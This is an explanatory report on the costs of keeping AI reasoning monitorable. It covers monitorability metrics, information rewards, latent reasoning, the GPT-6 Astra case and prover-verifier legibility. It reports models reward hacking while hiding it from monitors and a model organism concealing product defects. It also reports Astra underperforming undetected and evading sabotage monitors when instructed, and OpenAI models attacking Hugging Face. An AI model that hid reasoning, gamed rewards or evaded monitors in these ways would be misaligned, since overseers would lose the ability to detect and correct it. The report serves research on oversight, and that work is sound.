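Showing the reasoning to users creates another pressure to train it, because it then has to comply with the developer's content policies. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by a second model, so that the original text needs no such training. The developer then has to pay to run the second model.

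Even when training has put no pressure on the chain of thought, a model that can evade its monitor may write readable reasoning that leaves out what matters, so readability does not guarantee that the reasoning is complete.

### What ordinary training does to monitorability

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can also make reasoning easier to monitor. The usual measure of this ease in the research is g-mean², the share of relevant cases that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of relevant cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

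Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, followed this score while they trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The reward covered only correctness and format. For most of the tests, they added hints to questions and measured how well another model could tell from the reasoning that a hint had affected the answer. The gains depended heavily on the training data:

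| Training data | Best gain in g-mean², steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Maths, code, science and instruction following | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Maths, code and science | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

These averages include some losses. Training the larger model on science made it slightly harder to monitor on science questions and much harder on code. The early column also uses each run's best score within 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

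Instruction-following tasks, which require an answer to meet stated constraints, seem especially useful. When Xiong and colleagues trained on the other three subjects and then on instruction following, the peak score was 0.64 for the larger model and 0.57 for the smaller one. Training on the three subjects alone gave 0.54 and 0.42. The two-stage runs lasted 1,200 steps and the others 800, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

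Capability rose in most of these runs, so the gains in monitorability did not require giving up performance. The exception was training on instruction following alone, which did not improve general capability. But more capable models were not reliably easier to monitor, and for some subjects capability and monitorability moved in opposite directions. Very hard training problems produced almost no gain in monitorability, and letting the models write more during training could reduce the gain even when it improved performance.

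The gains may also be weak evidence of faithfulness, since they coincided with more predictable responses and more attention to the question rather than with answers that depended more on the reasoning.

Results from much larger models are similar. In two of its frontier training runs, OpenAI found that monitorability rose early in reinforcement learning and then changed little. One test, for models that deliberately underperform, seemed to show a late decline, which Guan and colleagues later traced to noise. Late in training, the model had almost stopped underperforming on purpose, so the monitor mostly had to explain ordinary mistakes. OpenAI warns that two runs can't show what much longer training would do.

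### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Some rewards for reasoning don't depend on whether the text looks good. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that reasoning can help a monitor only if it carries information about the output. This isn't sufficient, because the information may be about something irrelevant or in a form that the monitor can't read.

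Their reward measures that information. For a prompt x, the model writes 16 pieces of reasoning, z₁ to z₁₆, each followed by an output. The score for reasoning z and its output o is

log P(o | z, x) − log [average over k of P(o | zₖ, x)].

The first term is high if the output is likely after its own reasoning, and the second is high if it is about as likely after any of the 16. Suppose an answer has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.16 after each of the other 15. The average is 0.2, so the score is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the probability were the same after all 16, the score would be 0. Averaged over many samples, the score estimates the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt. Calculating it doesn't require labeling which outputs are bad.

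An experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows why this helps. They trained a model on hard maths problems with a scoring flaw that accepted any negative number as correct. Under pressure from a monitor, the model would work out an answer of 1/2 and then submit −50. The working makes −50 no more likely than any other harmless-looking solution would, so the model earns almost none of the new reward. Announcing a plan to submit a negative number would make −50 predictable, but the monitor would penalise the announcement. A model can earn both rewards by working out an answer and then giving it.

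They tested the reward on this task, on a coding task and on translating theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In each case, a 7-billion-parameter model could earn the task reward by hacking:

- When they rewarded only the task, the monitor became much less accurate on the maths and Lean tasks, although nothing had penalised the reasoning.
- When they also rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, the monitor's accuracy dropped further on all three tasks.
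- When they added the information reward, the monitor stayed accurate on maths and code. Hacking never took hold on the maths task and disappeared from the coding task over the course of training. On the Lean task it became less common but did not disappear.

The first of these results weakens the case for leaving the reasoning alone, because doing so did not keep the text informative in two of the three tasks.

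Anwar and colleagues then used the reward as a separate training stage to repair models whose reasoning had already become uninformative. They dropped the task and monitor rewards and trained each model to maximise

information reward − β × (change in outputs from the starting model).

A larger β keeps the outputs closer to those of the starting model. The researchers tried this on three model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw for study.

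One coding model had learned to cheat and to hide it from the monitor. Repair training brought the monitor's accuracy back to about 79%, its level before any reinforcement learning, and cheating fell below its original rate.

Another was a customer-support model trained on documents about a company policy of concealing product defects and about a monitor that looked for signs of concealment. It denied a known defect in 75.7% of cases and disclosed it in 11.8%. A monitor reading its reasoning correctly judged whether it was being deceptive 72.8% of the time. After 200 steps of repair training, the model always disclosed the defect and the monitor was always right. The third model organism, which had learned to write very short reasoning, gives the clearest measurement of running cost.

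Repair training changed behaviour as well as text, even though the reward did not score behaviour. In a further test on Qwen3-32B, a model without an engineered flaw, compliance with harmful requests fell from 34.2% to between 5.3% and 11.5%, depending on β. This side effect is welcome, but a developer would want to check for others. In the same test, the rate at which the reasoning mentioned that the model might be in an evaluation rose from 11.8% to 28.1% with the largest β but fell to 7.2% with the smallest, so the training does not always make the reasoning more transparent.

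Anwar and colleagues list performance loss among the possible drawbacks of their reward. They also found it hard to optimise stably without a penalty for changing the outputs. The score uses the model's own probabilities, so a private code that only the model understood could score as high as plain English. They found anecdotal evidence of this in another environment and suggest calculating the score with a separate model's probabilities instead.

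### Paying with more tokens

The other monitorability tax is the extra computation that a readable model needs to reach the same performance. Developers have a strong incentive to shorten reasoning, since every token adds to the running cost. Anwar and colleagues measured what shortening does by training GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with a penalty on length. They scored legibility and coverage using the method of Emmons and colleagues, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and combined the two into a monitorability score by taking the square root of their product. The test was 198 difficult science questions:

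| Model | Accuracy | Legibility | Coverage | Monitorability | Mean reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1,221 |
| Shortened | 46% | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 316 |
| Shortened, then repaired with β = 0.05 | 47% | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 448 |
| Shortened, then repaired with β = 0.01 | 46% | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 886 |

The shortened text was as easy to follow as the original, but it left out more of the reasoning. Restoring most of what was missing raised monitorability from 0.80 to 0.90 and multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.8. Going from 0.80 to 0.86 took 132 more tokens per question, while going from 0.86 to 0.90 took another 438, about five times as many tokens for each 0.01 gained.

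Whether the repaired model increases token use depends on which model it replaces. It uses 2.8 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortened model, but 27% fewer than the original, with monitorability only 0.02 lower than the original's. The table shows no loss of accuracy in any version, but each accuracy figure has a standard error of four percentage points, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

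OpenAI's comparison varies both model size and reasoning length. A larger model does more computation in its activations for each token, so it may need to write less down. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, applied reinforcement learning to all of them on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It compared their monitorability at equal capability, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could generally match the capability of a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor.

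The extra computation is proportionally smaller than the extra text, because a small model uses less computation per token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the small model uses a tenth as much computation per token as the large model at low effort and writes 30 times as many tokens. It then uses three times as much computation in total. The developer could instead spend that computation on letting the large model write three times as much. In OpenAI's results, this gave slightly more capability and much less monitorability. OpenAI can therefore describe the tax either as extra computation or as a small loss of capability.

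These results have several limitations. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The capability tests were close to the training tasks, so the small models might compare less well on unfamiliar work. OpenAI also didn't count waiting time, which matters because a model writes its tokens one after another.

A developer can limit some of the running cost to cases that look suspicious. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they answered, such as whether they had done something "sketchy", and gave the monitor the new reasoning as well. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning, since the models' replies revealed less. A developer can also use more computation for the monitor. Extra thinking improves the monitor faster when it can read the chain of thought than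 when it sees only actions and answers.

Requiring only monitorability rather than full faithfulness also saves tokens. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model multiplies long numbers without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The monitor can supply this fact itself, so writing it out would only use more tokens.

All these figures compare models that do their multi-step reasoning largely in text. Baker and colleagues point out that developers could also save tokens with architectures that do more computation per token, for instance by running the same layers several times. If such a design matched today's models while using far fewer tokens, keeping reasoning readable would also mean giving up those savings.

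## The cost of not letting a model reason in its activations

A developer who requires long reasoning to pass through text gives up whatever a model could gain from latent reasoning, which takes place in its activations. The two main methods of latent reasoning are recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times before producing each token, and continuous thoughts, which pass activations directly from one step to the next instead of producing tokens. In the strictest comparison so far, recurrent depth saved 7% to 18% of training compute. Continuous thoughts could in theory save far more on some problems, but the evidence for them comes from small models.

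Refusing both designs may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that models need to write less as they become more capable, even if their architecture stays the same.

### Why text is a narrow channel

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. The activations behind that choice might be 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. The model doesn't use all of that capacity, but the token still leaves out much of what the model has just computed, such as how close the second-best option was.

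Attention also carries information to later positions, but if a result first appears in layer 40, later positions can use it only in layer 41 and above. To get the result back to the first layer, the model has to write it as a token.

### Continuous thoughts

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) removed this bottleneck in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, works in three steps:

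1. The model reads the question, and its last layer produces a list of numbers at the final position.
2. An ordinary model would use this list to pick a token. Coconut instead feeds the list back into the first layer as the next input, and repeats this a set number of times.
3. The model then switches back to text and writes its answer.

Nobody can write out correct continuous thoughts for a model to copy, so Hao and colleagues started with written reasoning and replaced it with continuous thoughts in stages, beginning with the first step. At each stage, the model still had to produce the remaining steps and the answer, which taught it what the continuous thoughts needed to contain.

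With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut scored 97% on a logic task that requires searching among many possible deductions, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On grade-school maths, it scored 34%, compared with 43% for written reasoning. On both tasks, it used about a third as many reasoning steps as written reasoning used tokens.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), by Zhu, Hao and colleagues, offers a theory of why continuous thoughts help with search. The problem is to decide which places someone can reach in a network of one-way streets. Suppose streets lead from S to A and B, from A to C, from B to D, and from D to T. A continuous thought can hold the sum of the vectors for every place reached so far:

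| Continuous thought | Places it holds |
|---|---|
| Start | S |
| First | S, A, B |
| Second | S, A, B, C, D |
| Third | S, A, B, C, D, T |

A written chain that names one place at a time might follow A to C, reach a dead end and have to go back. Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem with D continuous thoughts, where D is the number of streets on the longest of the shortest routes. The best construction they knew of with written steps was Merrill and Sabharwal's, in which the number of steps grows with the square of the number of places. For 1,000 places and a D of 20, that is 20 continuous thoughts compared with about a million written steps.

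These figures compare two constructions and don't prove that reasoning in text needs a million steps. An ordinary search program follows each street at most once, so a better method of reasoning in text may need far fewer steps when there are only a few thousand streets. The construction that uses a list of numbers gives each place its own direction in that list, so the list has to grow with the number of possible places.

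Holding many paths at once works here because the next step, following every street that leads out, is the same for all of them. In a long calculation, each step needs the exact result of the previous one, so a blend of several possible results is much less useful. This may be partly why Coconut did worse than written reasoning on maths.

A model can also pass activations forward while continuing to write. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* describes the full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026 that combines each new token with the final activations from the position before it. In a billion-parameter base model, the design shortened written reasoning on maths problems without reducing accuracy. But the shortening disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They also didn't test whether adding ordinary layers would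 have shortened the reasoning just as much.

### Recurrent depth

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model, shows how recurrent depth works. Each token's activations pass through the same 22 layers twice before the model chooses the next token. It can therefore take 44 sequential steps while storing the weights of only 22 layers. As Raschka explains, it still needs about as much computation per token, and as much memory for earlier positions, as a model with 44 separate layers.

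Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model from Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), runs two layers once, loops through the next four, then runs two more once. The number of loops varied randomly during training, so the user can choose how many to run. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Performance on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while maths and coding benefited from more. ByteDance's Ouro runs 48 layers four times, or 192 layers per token.

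These models still choose a token after the last loop, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through text. Two loops can at most double the number of steps between tokens. With hundreds of loops, a model could do much more of its reasoning without writing anything.

### What looping gains at equal compute

Huginn and Ouro match or beat much larger ordinary models on reasoning benchmarks. But *SMELT* (2026) points out that these comparisons roughly match the number of stored weights without controlling for the extra computation. Running Ouro's stack of layers four times takes four times as much computation per token as running it once. A developer needs to know whether using that computation for a larger ordinary model would help more.

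Dense models, which use all their weights on every token, generally gain less from repeating layers than from spending the same computation on separate layers. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) compared models in which every token passed through 20 layers, some of them repeated. They estimated that running a block of layers r times is worth r^0.46 separate blocks. Running it four times takes four times the computation but is worth only about 1.9 blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but training it took as much computation as training an ordinary model with a billion.

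The disadvantage grew with the number of loops and persisted when two models were trained with about 20 times the largest earlier budget. A better method of passing information between loops raised the exponent from about 0.46 to 0.65, and two-loop models then matched or beat ordinary models at some budgets.

These comparisons measure how well a model predicts text, and the results may differ for reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues had earlier found that looped models were worse at prediction than ordinary models given equal compute, but did disproportionately well on reasoning tasks. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on maths word problems, though their models may have been too small to show one.

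Looping does better in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many small subnetworks (experts). Such a model can store more weights without doing more computation per token. *SMELT* used this to keep a looped model's computation, stored weights and memory nearly equal to those of an unlooped model. In one example, it ran the middle 6 of 12 layers twice. It narrowed each layer from 1,280 numbers to 1,056 to offset the extra computation, then raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the lost weights.

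With this design, the looped models needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute to predict text equally well, so a developer who refused to use looping would need about 7% to 22% more compute. The advantage was largest for code.

Other comparisons are less favourable:

- *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary mixture-of-experts models scaled best, followed by looped mixture-of-experts models, ordinary dense models and looped dense models. It didn't equalise the number of stored weights, which may explain why looping lost there and won in *SMELT*.
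- *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) found that separate layers generally gave better results for the same training compute. Two loops came close to the best trade-off, and four did worse.
- *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) trained models on limited data. A looped model scored 76.2% on a grammar test, against 70.8% for a 48-layer ordinary model that used as much computation per answer. But the ordinary models got worse as they got deeper, and the shallowest scored 75.2%, so a developer could have had nearly the same result with less computation and no loops.

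For training on ordinary text, avoiding recurrent depth currently loses little or nothing. But none of these experiments measures what a developer would lose by keeping all long reasoning in text. That would require comparing a strong reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens with an equally well-trained one that does the same work in its activations.

### The GPT-6 Astra case

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which it released two days later. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that several experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Kahn also quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who pointed out that investigators had needed the chains of thought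 to work out how several OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in its frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that GPT-4 could do little reasoning before it had to write something down. If Astra can do at most twice as much, it must still write out much of any difficult solution.

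Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses some form of looping, but notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. The difference may matter little for monitoring, because twice as many separate layers would also allow twice as many steps between tokens.

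Astra is nonetheless harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Earlier that year, OpenAI had found that its reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought.

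OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from less informative reasoning rather than better behaviour.

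### What is making models harder to monitor?

Raschka doubts that looping explains Astra's result. The drop in monitorability was mainly associated with shorter, less informative reasoning, and more capable models often write less because they have fewer mistakes to correct. In the previous generation, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance. Pachocki also said in September that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture.

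OpenAI published evidence for several causes on 10 November. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study that Pachocki co-authored, used two indirect measures. No-CoT capability is what a model can do without writing any reasoning, and CoT controllability is how well it can shape its reasoning text on request. They found that:

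- Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improve no-CoT capability.
- Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one eighth would have a perplexity of 8. Raising that probability to one quarter would lower the perplexity to 4. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers have spent years trying to lower perplexity, and that in November Pachocki proposed it as a common measure of progress across companies.

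Wang and colleagues describe their two measures as imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write out its reasoning, and a model that can control its reasoning text may never use that ability to mislead anyone. They still conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) argues that both perplexity and architecture matter. The post collects evidence that models with lower perplexity consistently do more without written reasoning. It also tests whether Astra does better than its perplexity alone would predict. OpenAI had included Astra when fitting its trend line, and an unusual model pulls such a line towards itself, so the post fits the line to earlier models only.

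The result appears in Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. Astra's no-CoT score was about 6.6 standard deviations above the new line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was about 8 above it on another. For example, if earlier models' scores were typically two percentage points from the line, 6.6 standard deviations would be about 13 points.

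Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance if the old trend still applies. They suggest that something besides perplexity helped Astra, and recurrent depth is an obvious candidate. But the comparison can't separate the effect of recurrent depth from the effects of everything else OpenAI changed between generations, such as training data and reinforcement learning. The standard deviation is also uncertain when few models determine the line, and the trend may not stay linear at perplexities below those of the earlier models.

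The post's findings are compatible with Pachocki's September statement. Readable reasoning could be eroding for reasons unrelated to architecture while recurrent depth speeds up the erosion. A maximum of twice GPT-4's depth also doesn't rule out a large effect, because some problems may need slightly more steps than GPT-4 could take without writing, and a model with twice the depth could solve them silently.

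The UK's AI Security Institute has independent evidence of the wider trend. In May 2026, it warned that AI systems might become harder to oversee, and it then tracked the relevant properties while testing frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2 December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The report covers monitoring of actions as well as reasoning text, so the decline may not be due to latent reasoning alone.

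### How the cost could change over time

The explanations have different consequences for a developer who wants to keep reasoning readable:

| Main cause | What the developer could do | How the cost might change |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent depth | Use ordinary layers | About 7% to 22% more training compute by the most favourable estimate for looping; more if better forms of looping appear |
| Lower perplexity | Use a weaker base model that writes more | Rises with each generation |
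| Reinforcement learning and model-generated data | Change the training, or add a stage that makes reasoning more informative | Extra training and probably more tokens, with no clear reason to keep rising |

If architecture were the main cause, companies could protect readable reasoning by agreeing not to loop their models. But developers could easily get around a rule against loops alone by adding ordinary layers. A limit on the total depth of computation per token would cover both.

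The third cause also looks manageable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an added training stage with an information reward, which might offset some of the effects of reinforcement learning. The reward doesn't remove a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning.

Developers would give up much more to avoid the second cause, because lower perplexity is a large part of what makes a new model better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation needs a third as much computation as the last for the same performance. A developer who kept today's base model to preserve its written reasoning would need three times as much computation as competitors after one generation, nine times after two and 27 times after three. Eventually, the old model might not match competitors however much it wrote, and the developer would lose capability as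 well.

How soon this matters depends on what a monitor has to catch. According to Barlark, the post estimates that OpenAI's internal model can, without visible reasoning, do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes (plausible range 15 to 50). If the trend continues, the task length will reach an hour in 2027. A model that can do 25 minutes' worth of human planning in its activations may not need to write out its plan for a simple act of sabotage, but it would probably still need to write out some of its reasoning during a project that takes a person several days.

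Until recently, developers could ask a model for written reasoning on hard problems with little loss, because the model needed the text to solve them. Models can now solve some of these problems without writing out their reasoning, so the same request may produce text that plays no part in finding the answer. To make the text informative again, developers would also have to require it to be faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

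## Training freely first and translating afterwards

A developer could try to avoid these drawbacks by letting a model learn in whatever form works best, then producing a readable version of the result. The original model loses no accuracy if people keep using it. But producing the translation may be as hard as training a legible model would have been, and readers may learn little from it about how the original works.

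For decision trees, translation can be very hard. A bank that queries its opaque model to build a matching tree is a proper learner with membership queries, so the hardness theorems of Koch and colleagues apply. Their first paper on the subject showed that finding the smallest tree remains NP-hard even if the tree only has to match the model on a short list of given applicants.

Those theorems cover every possible model, including ones that training on real data would never produce. A network that has learned a simple rule may be easier to translate, because its activations may already contain the parts of the rule.

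### Reading a tree out of a network

Boix-Adserà (2024) builds a theory on this idea in *Towards a theory of model distillation*. Distillation means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that behaves almost identically. In PAC-distillation, the algorithm receives the model f, including its weights, and some unlabelled inputs drawn from the distribution D. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a model g of the required form that disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from D. An ordinary PAC learner would receive only the sampled inputs and f's outputs on them, so distilling f into a given form is never harder than learning it in that form from examples.

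Translating a trained model is sometimes far easier than learning its rule from data, even for someone who can only run the model. Suppose a bank's model bases its decisions on 5 of 100 attributes. Learning such a rule from noisy examples is thought to take on the order of 100⁵, or ten billion, steps. Once the model is trained, the bank can find two applicants whom it treats differently, change half of the attributes on which they differ, and see whether the decision changes. Each run halves the number of candidate attributes, so about seven runs identify one that matters. Ignoring constants, recovering the whole rule with 99% confidence takes about 180 runs. Someone still has to train the model, which takes most of the computation.

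Trees are harder, so Boix-Adserà makes an assumption about the network's activations. Each path down from the root of a tree corresponds to an AND, such as "employed AND not in arrears". The assumption is that for every such AND in some small tree that the network computes, a weighted sum of the activations equals 1 when the AND is true and 0 when it is false. The weights must not be too large. Researchers have found in many experiments that trained networks represent high-level features in roughly this way, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis.

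The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For every attribute and its negation, fit a weighted sum of the activations, called a linear probe, and keep the attribute or negation if the probe predicts it well.
2. Extend each survivor by one more attribute or negation, probe the resulting ANDs, and repeat down to the depth of the tree.
3. Combine the ANDs found in this way into the tree that agrees with the network most often.

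The search stays manageable because a network can represent only a limited number of ANDs like this with small weights. Boix-Adserà tested a version of the algorithm on networks trained to imitate random trees over 100 attributes. A tree of depth 5 could use any of about 2.5 billion ANDs. The algorithm kept the best 1,000 at each level, so it probed only about 540,000 of them, or 0.02%. In four of five cases the extracted tree matched the true one on essentially every input, and in the fifth it matched on 97%.

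This is compatible with the theorem of Koch and colleagues, which holds even when the learner has a complete description of the model. Boix-Adserà in effect assumes that training has already done the hard search and that a probe can find the ANDs of the smallest tree in the network's activations. Koch and colleagues make no such assumption. Their proof uses a network that recognises the edges of a graph, which anyone who has the graph can write down. That network's activations need not contain the ANDs, since putting them there would require finding a small vertex cover first.

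The guarantee is also limited because, for an arbitrary distribution of inputs, the running time includes a factor that grows like 2ʳ, where r is the depth of the tree. At depth 20, 2ʳ is about a million. The factor disappears if every attribute is an independent coin toss, but a bank's attributes are not like that.

Distillation can also take very little data. If every model in the original class has an arbitrarily close match of the required form, about log(1/δ)/ε unlabelled inputs are enough, however large the two classes are. For 5% error (ε = 0.05) and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), that is around 92 inputs, ignoring constants, although the proof doesn't give a fast way to use them. If no close match exists and the bank wants the best available approximation, in some cases no finite number of inputs is enough.

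### When a tree is the wrong form

A network may have learned something that no small decision tree can express. Suppose it decides whether someone can get from one place to another along one-way streets. A simple way to do this is to mark the starting place, then repeatedly mark any place that a street reaches from a marked one. A decision tree that checks one street at a time needs a separate leaf for every route that doesn't visit a place twice, which means nearly ten million leaves for 12 places.

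*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends Boix-Adserà's theory to algorithms of this kind. The target is a graph neural network that applies the same local rule at every point of a graph and repeats it several times. The rule is a small decision tree, so a person can read it. Under an assumption similar to Boix-Adserà's, extraction is tractable if the numbers of repetitions and points are fixed and the tree is shallow. The paper conjectures that, in general, extraction time must grow exponentially with the number of points.

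So anyone translating a network has to guess what kind of procedure it learned before looking for the pieces of that procedure. Nobody knows which kind to try for a language model that solves problems in many different ways, and researchers have mostly used ordinary text instead.

### Training one model to be correct and checkable

No comparable theorem covers translation into text, so the evidence comes from experiments. The starting point is the prover-verifier game that Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used in 2024 to make solutions to grade-school maths problems easier to check. A large model, the prover, writes the solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct.

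Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a mix of solutions from the current prover and earlier versions. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning against that verifier. For each problem, the prover is instructed to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier accepts, but the helpful prover's solutions should be correct and the sneaky prover's incorrect. The sneaky solutions give the verifier subtler mistakes to learn from in the next round.

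In the version that worked best, the reward depends on how far a solution's score is above or below the average for its batch:

| Solution | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 above | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect | 0.8 above | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Either | Below | −1 | −1 |

A verifier much smaller than the prover, with about a thousandth of its computation, worked well. Training became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and when the two models had equal computation, the prover was accurate but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better training settings would have fixed both problems.

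To test whether the solutions were easier for people to check, they also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each one. For comparison, they trained a prover only to get correct answers. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways and eventually became unintelligible. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. After the prover-verifier game, the prover was substantially more accurate than before any of this training, and the contractors judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the original ones.

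In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), the prover trained to be legible reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correct answers. This loss of 20 percentage points is the legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues thought their result might overstate the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the prover's working and the proof for the reader. A person solving a hard problem usually works on scrap paper first and writes out a clean solution later. The researchers suggested training a second model to write the clean version.

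### Separating the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee carried out this suggestion by training a solver for correct answers alone and then leaving it unchanged. A translator takes the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. In its sneaky role, the translator also receives the correct answer and writes a solution supporting a different one.

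This required changing the definition of checkability. Kirchner and colleagues counted a prover as checkable only if it was always correct. Kim and Lee's definition allows the solver to make mistakes, but the verifier must accept the translator's solution when its answer is right and reject any solution whose answer is wrong. They proved that if the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translator responds as well as possible, at equilibrium the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier meets both conditions. Real training only approximates this equilibrium.

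They tested four systems on 1,024 grade-school maths problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

Translation changed the score by about one problem in a thousand, while joint training cut the solver's accuracy by more than half. This is the most direct comparison so far of demanding legibility during training and adding it afterwards, but it is weaker than it appears from these figures.

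The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the translator can keep the solver's accuracy by doing little more than copying. Its answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. The separate solver could also reason before anyone asked for a proof, whereas the jointly trained model had to write its proof straight away. Kim and Lee say this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the joint model's low score. Letting the joint model think privately first would test this, but they leave that for future work.

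The models were also small. The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee trained the translator for eight rounds but stopped training the joint model after four, when its sneaky role could no longer catch up with its helpful one.

The largest gap is that nobody tested whether people could check the translations more easily. Kim and Lee report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured. One of their examples shows why this isn't enough. A library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, and the problem is to find the total. Before training, the translator worked out 3 × 42 = 126, added 42 and answered 168. After eight rounds, it worked out 126 and answered 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps and answered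 126. A reader would have to do the missing addition to tell which answer was right.

The solver was also wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator then had to write up a wrong answer. Kim and Lee tried to discourage persuasive write-ups of wrong answers by making the reward negative when the verifier's score was above average. But a below-average score earned a flat −2. They compared four solutions at a time and rescaled the scores, which kept every score below about 1.8, so a persuasive defence of a wrong answer still earned more than an unpersuasive one.

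Separating the two jobs should preserve accuracy, because the answer is fixed before translation begins. The experiment doesn't settle how much easier to check a translator can make the solutions. Translation also takes extra computation, because the system writes a second text for each question. A developer can reduce this by translating only the solutions that somebody wants to check, which isn't possible when the readable text is also the model's reasoning.

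### A good proof may not be the model's reason

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer. This is much weaker than requiring it to reflect the computation that produced the answer. They prompt the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but the reward depends only on the answer and the verifier's score. If the solver had memorised the answer from its training data, the translator could still write a perfect derivation.

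That derivation is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. But a company that wants to know whether the solver can handle unfamiliar problems would learn nothing from it and might be misled.

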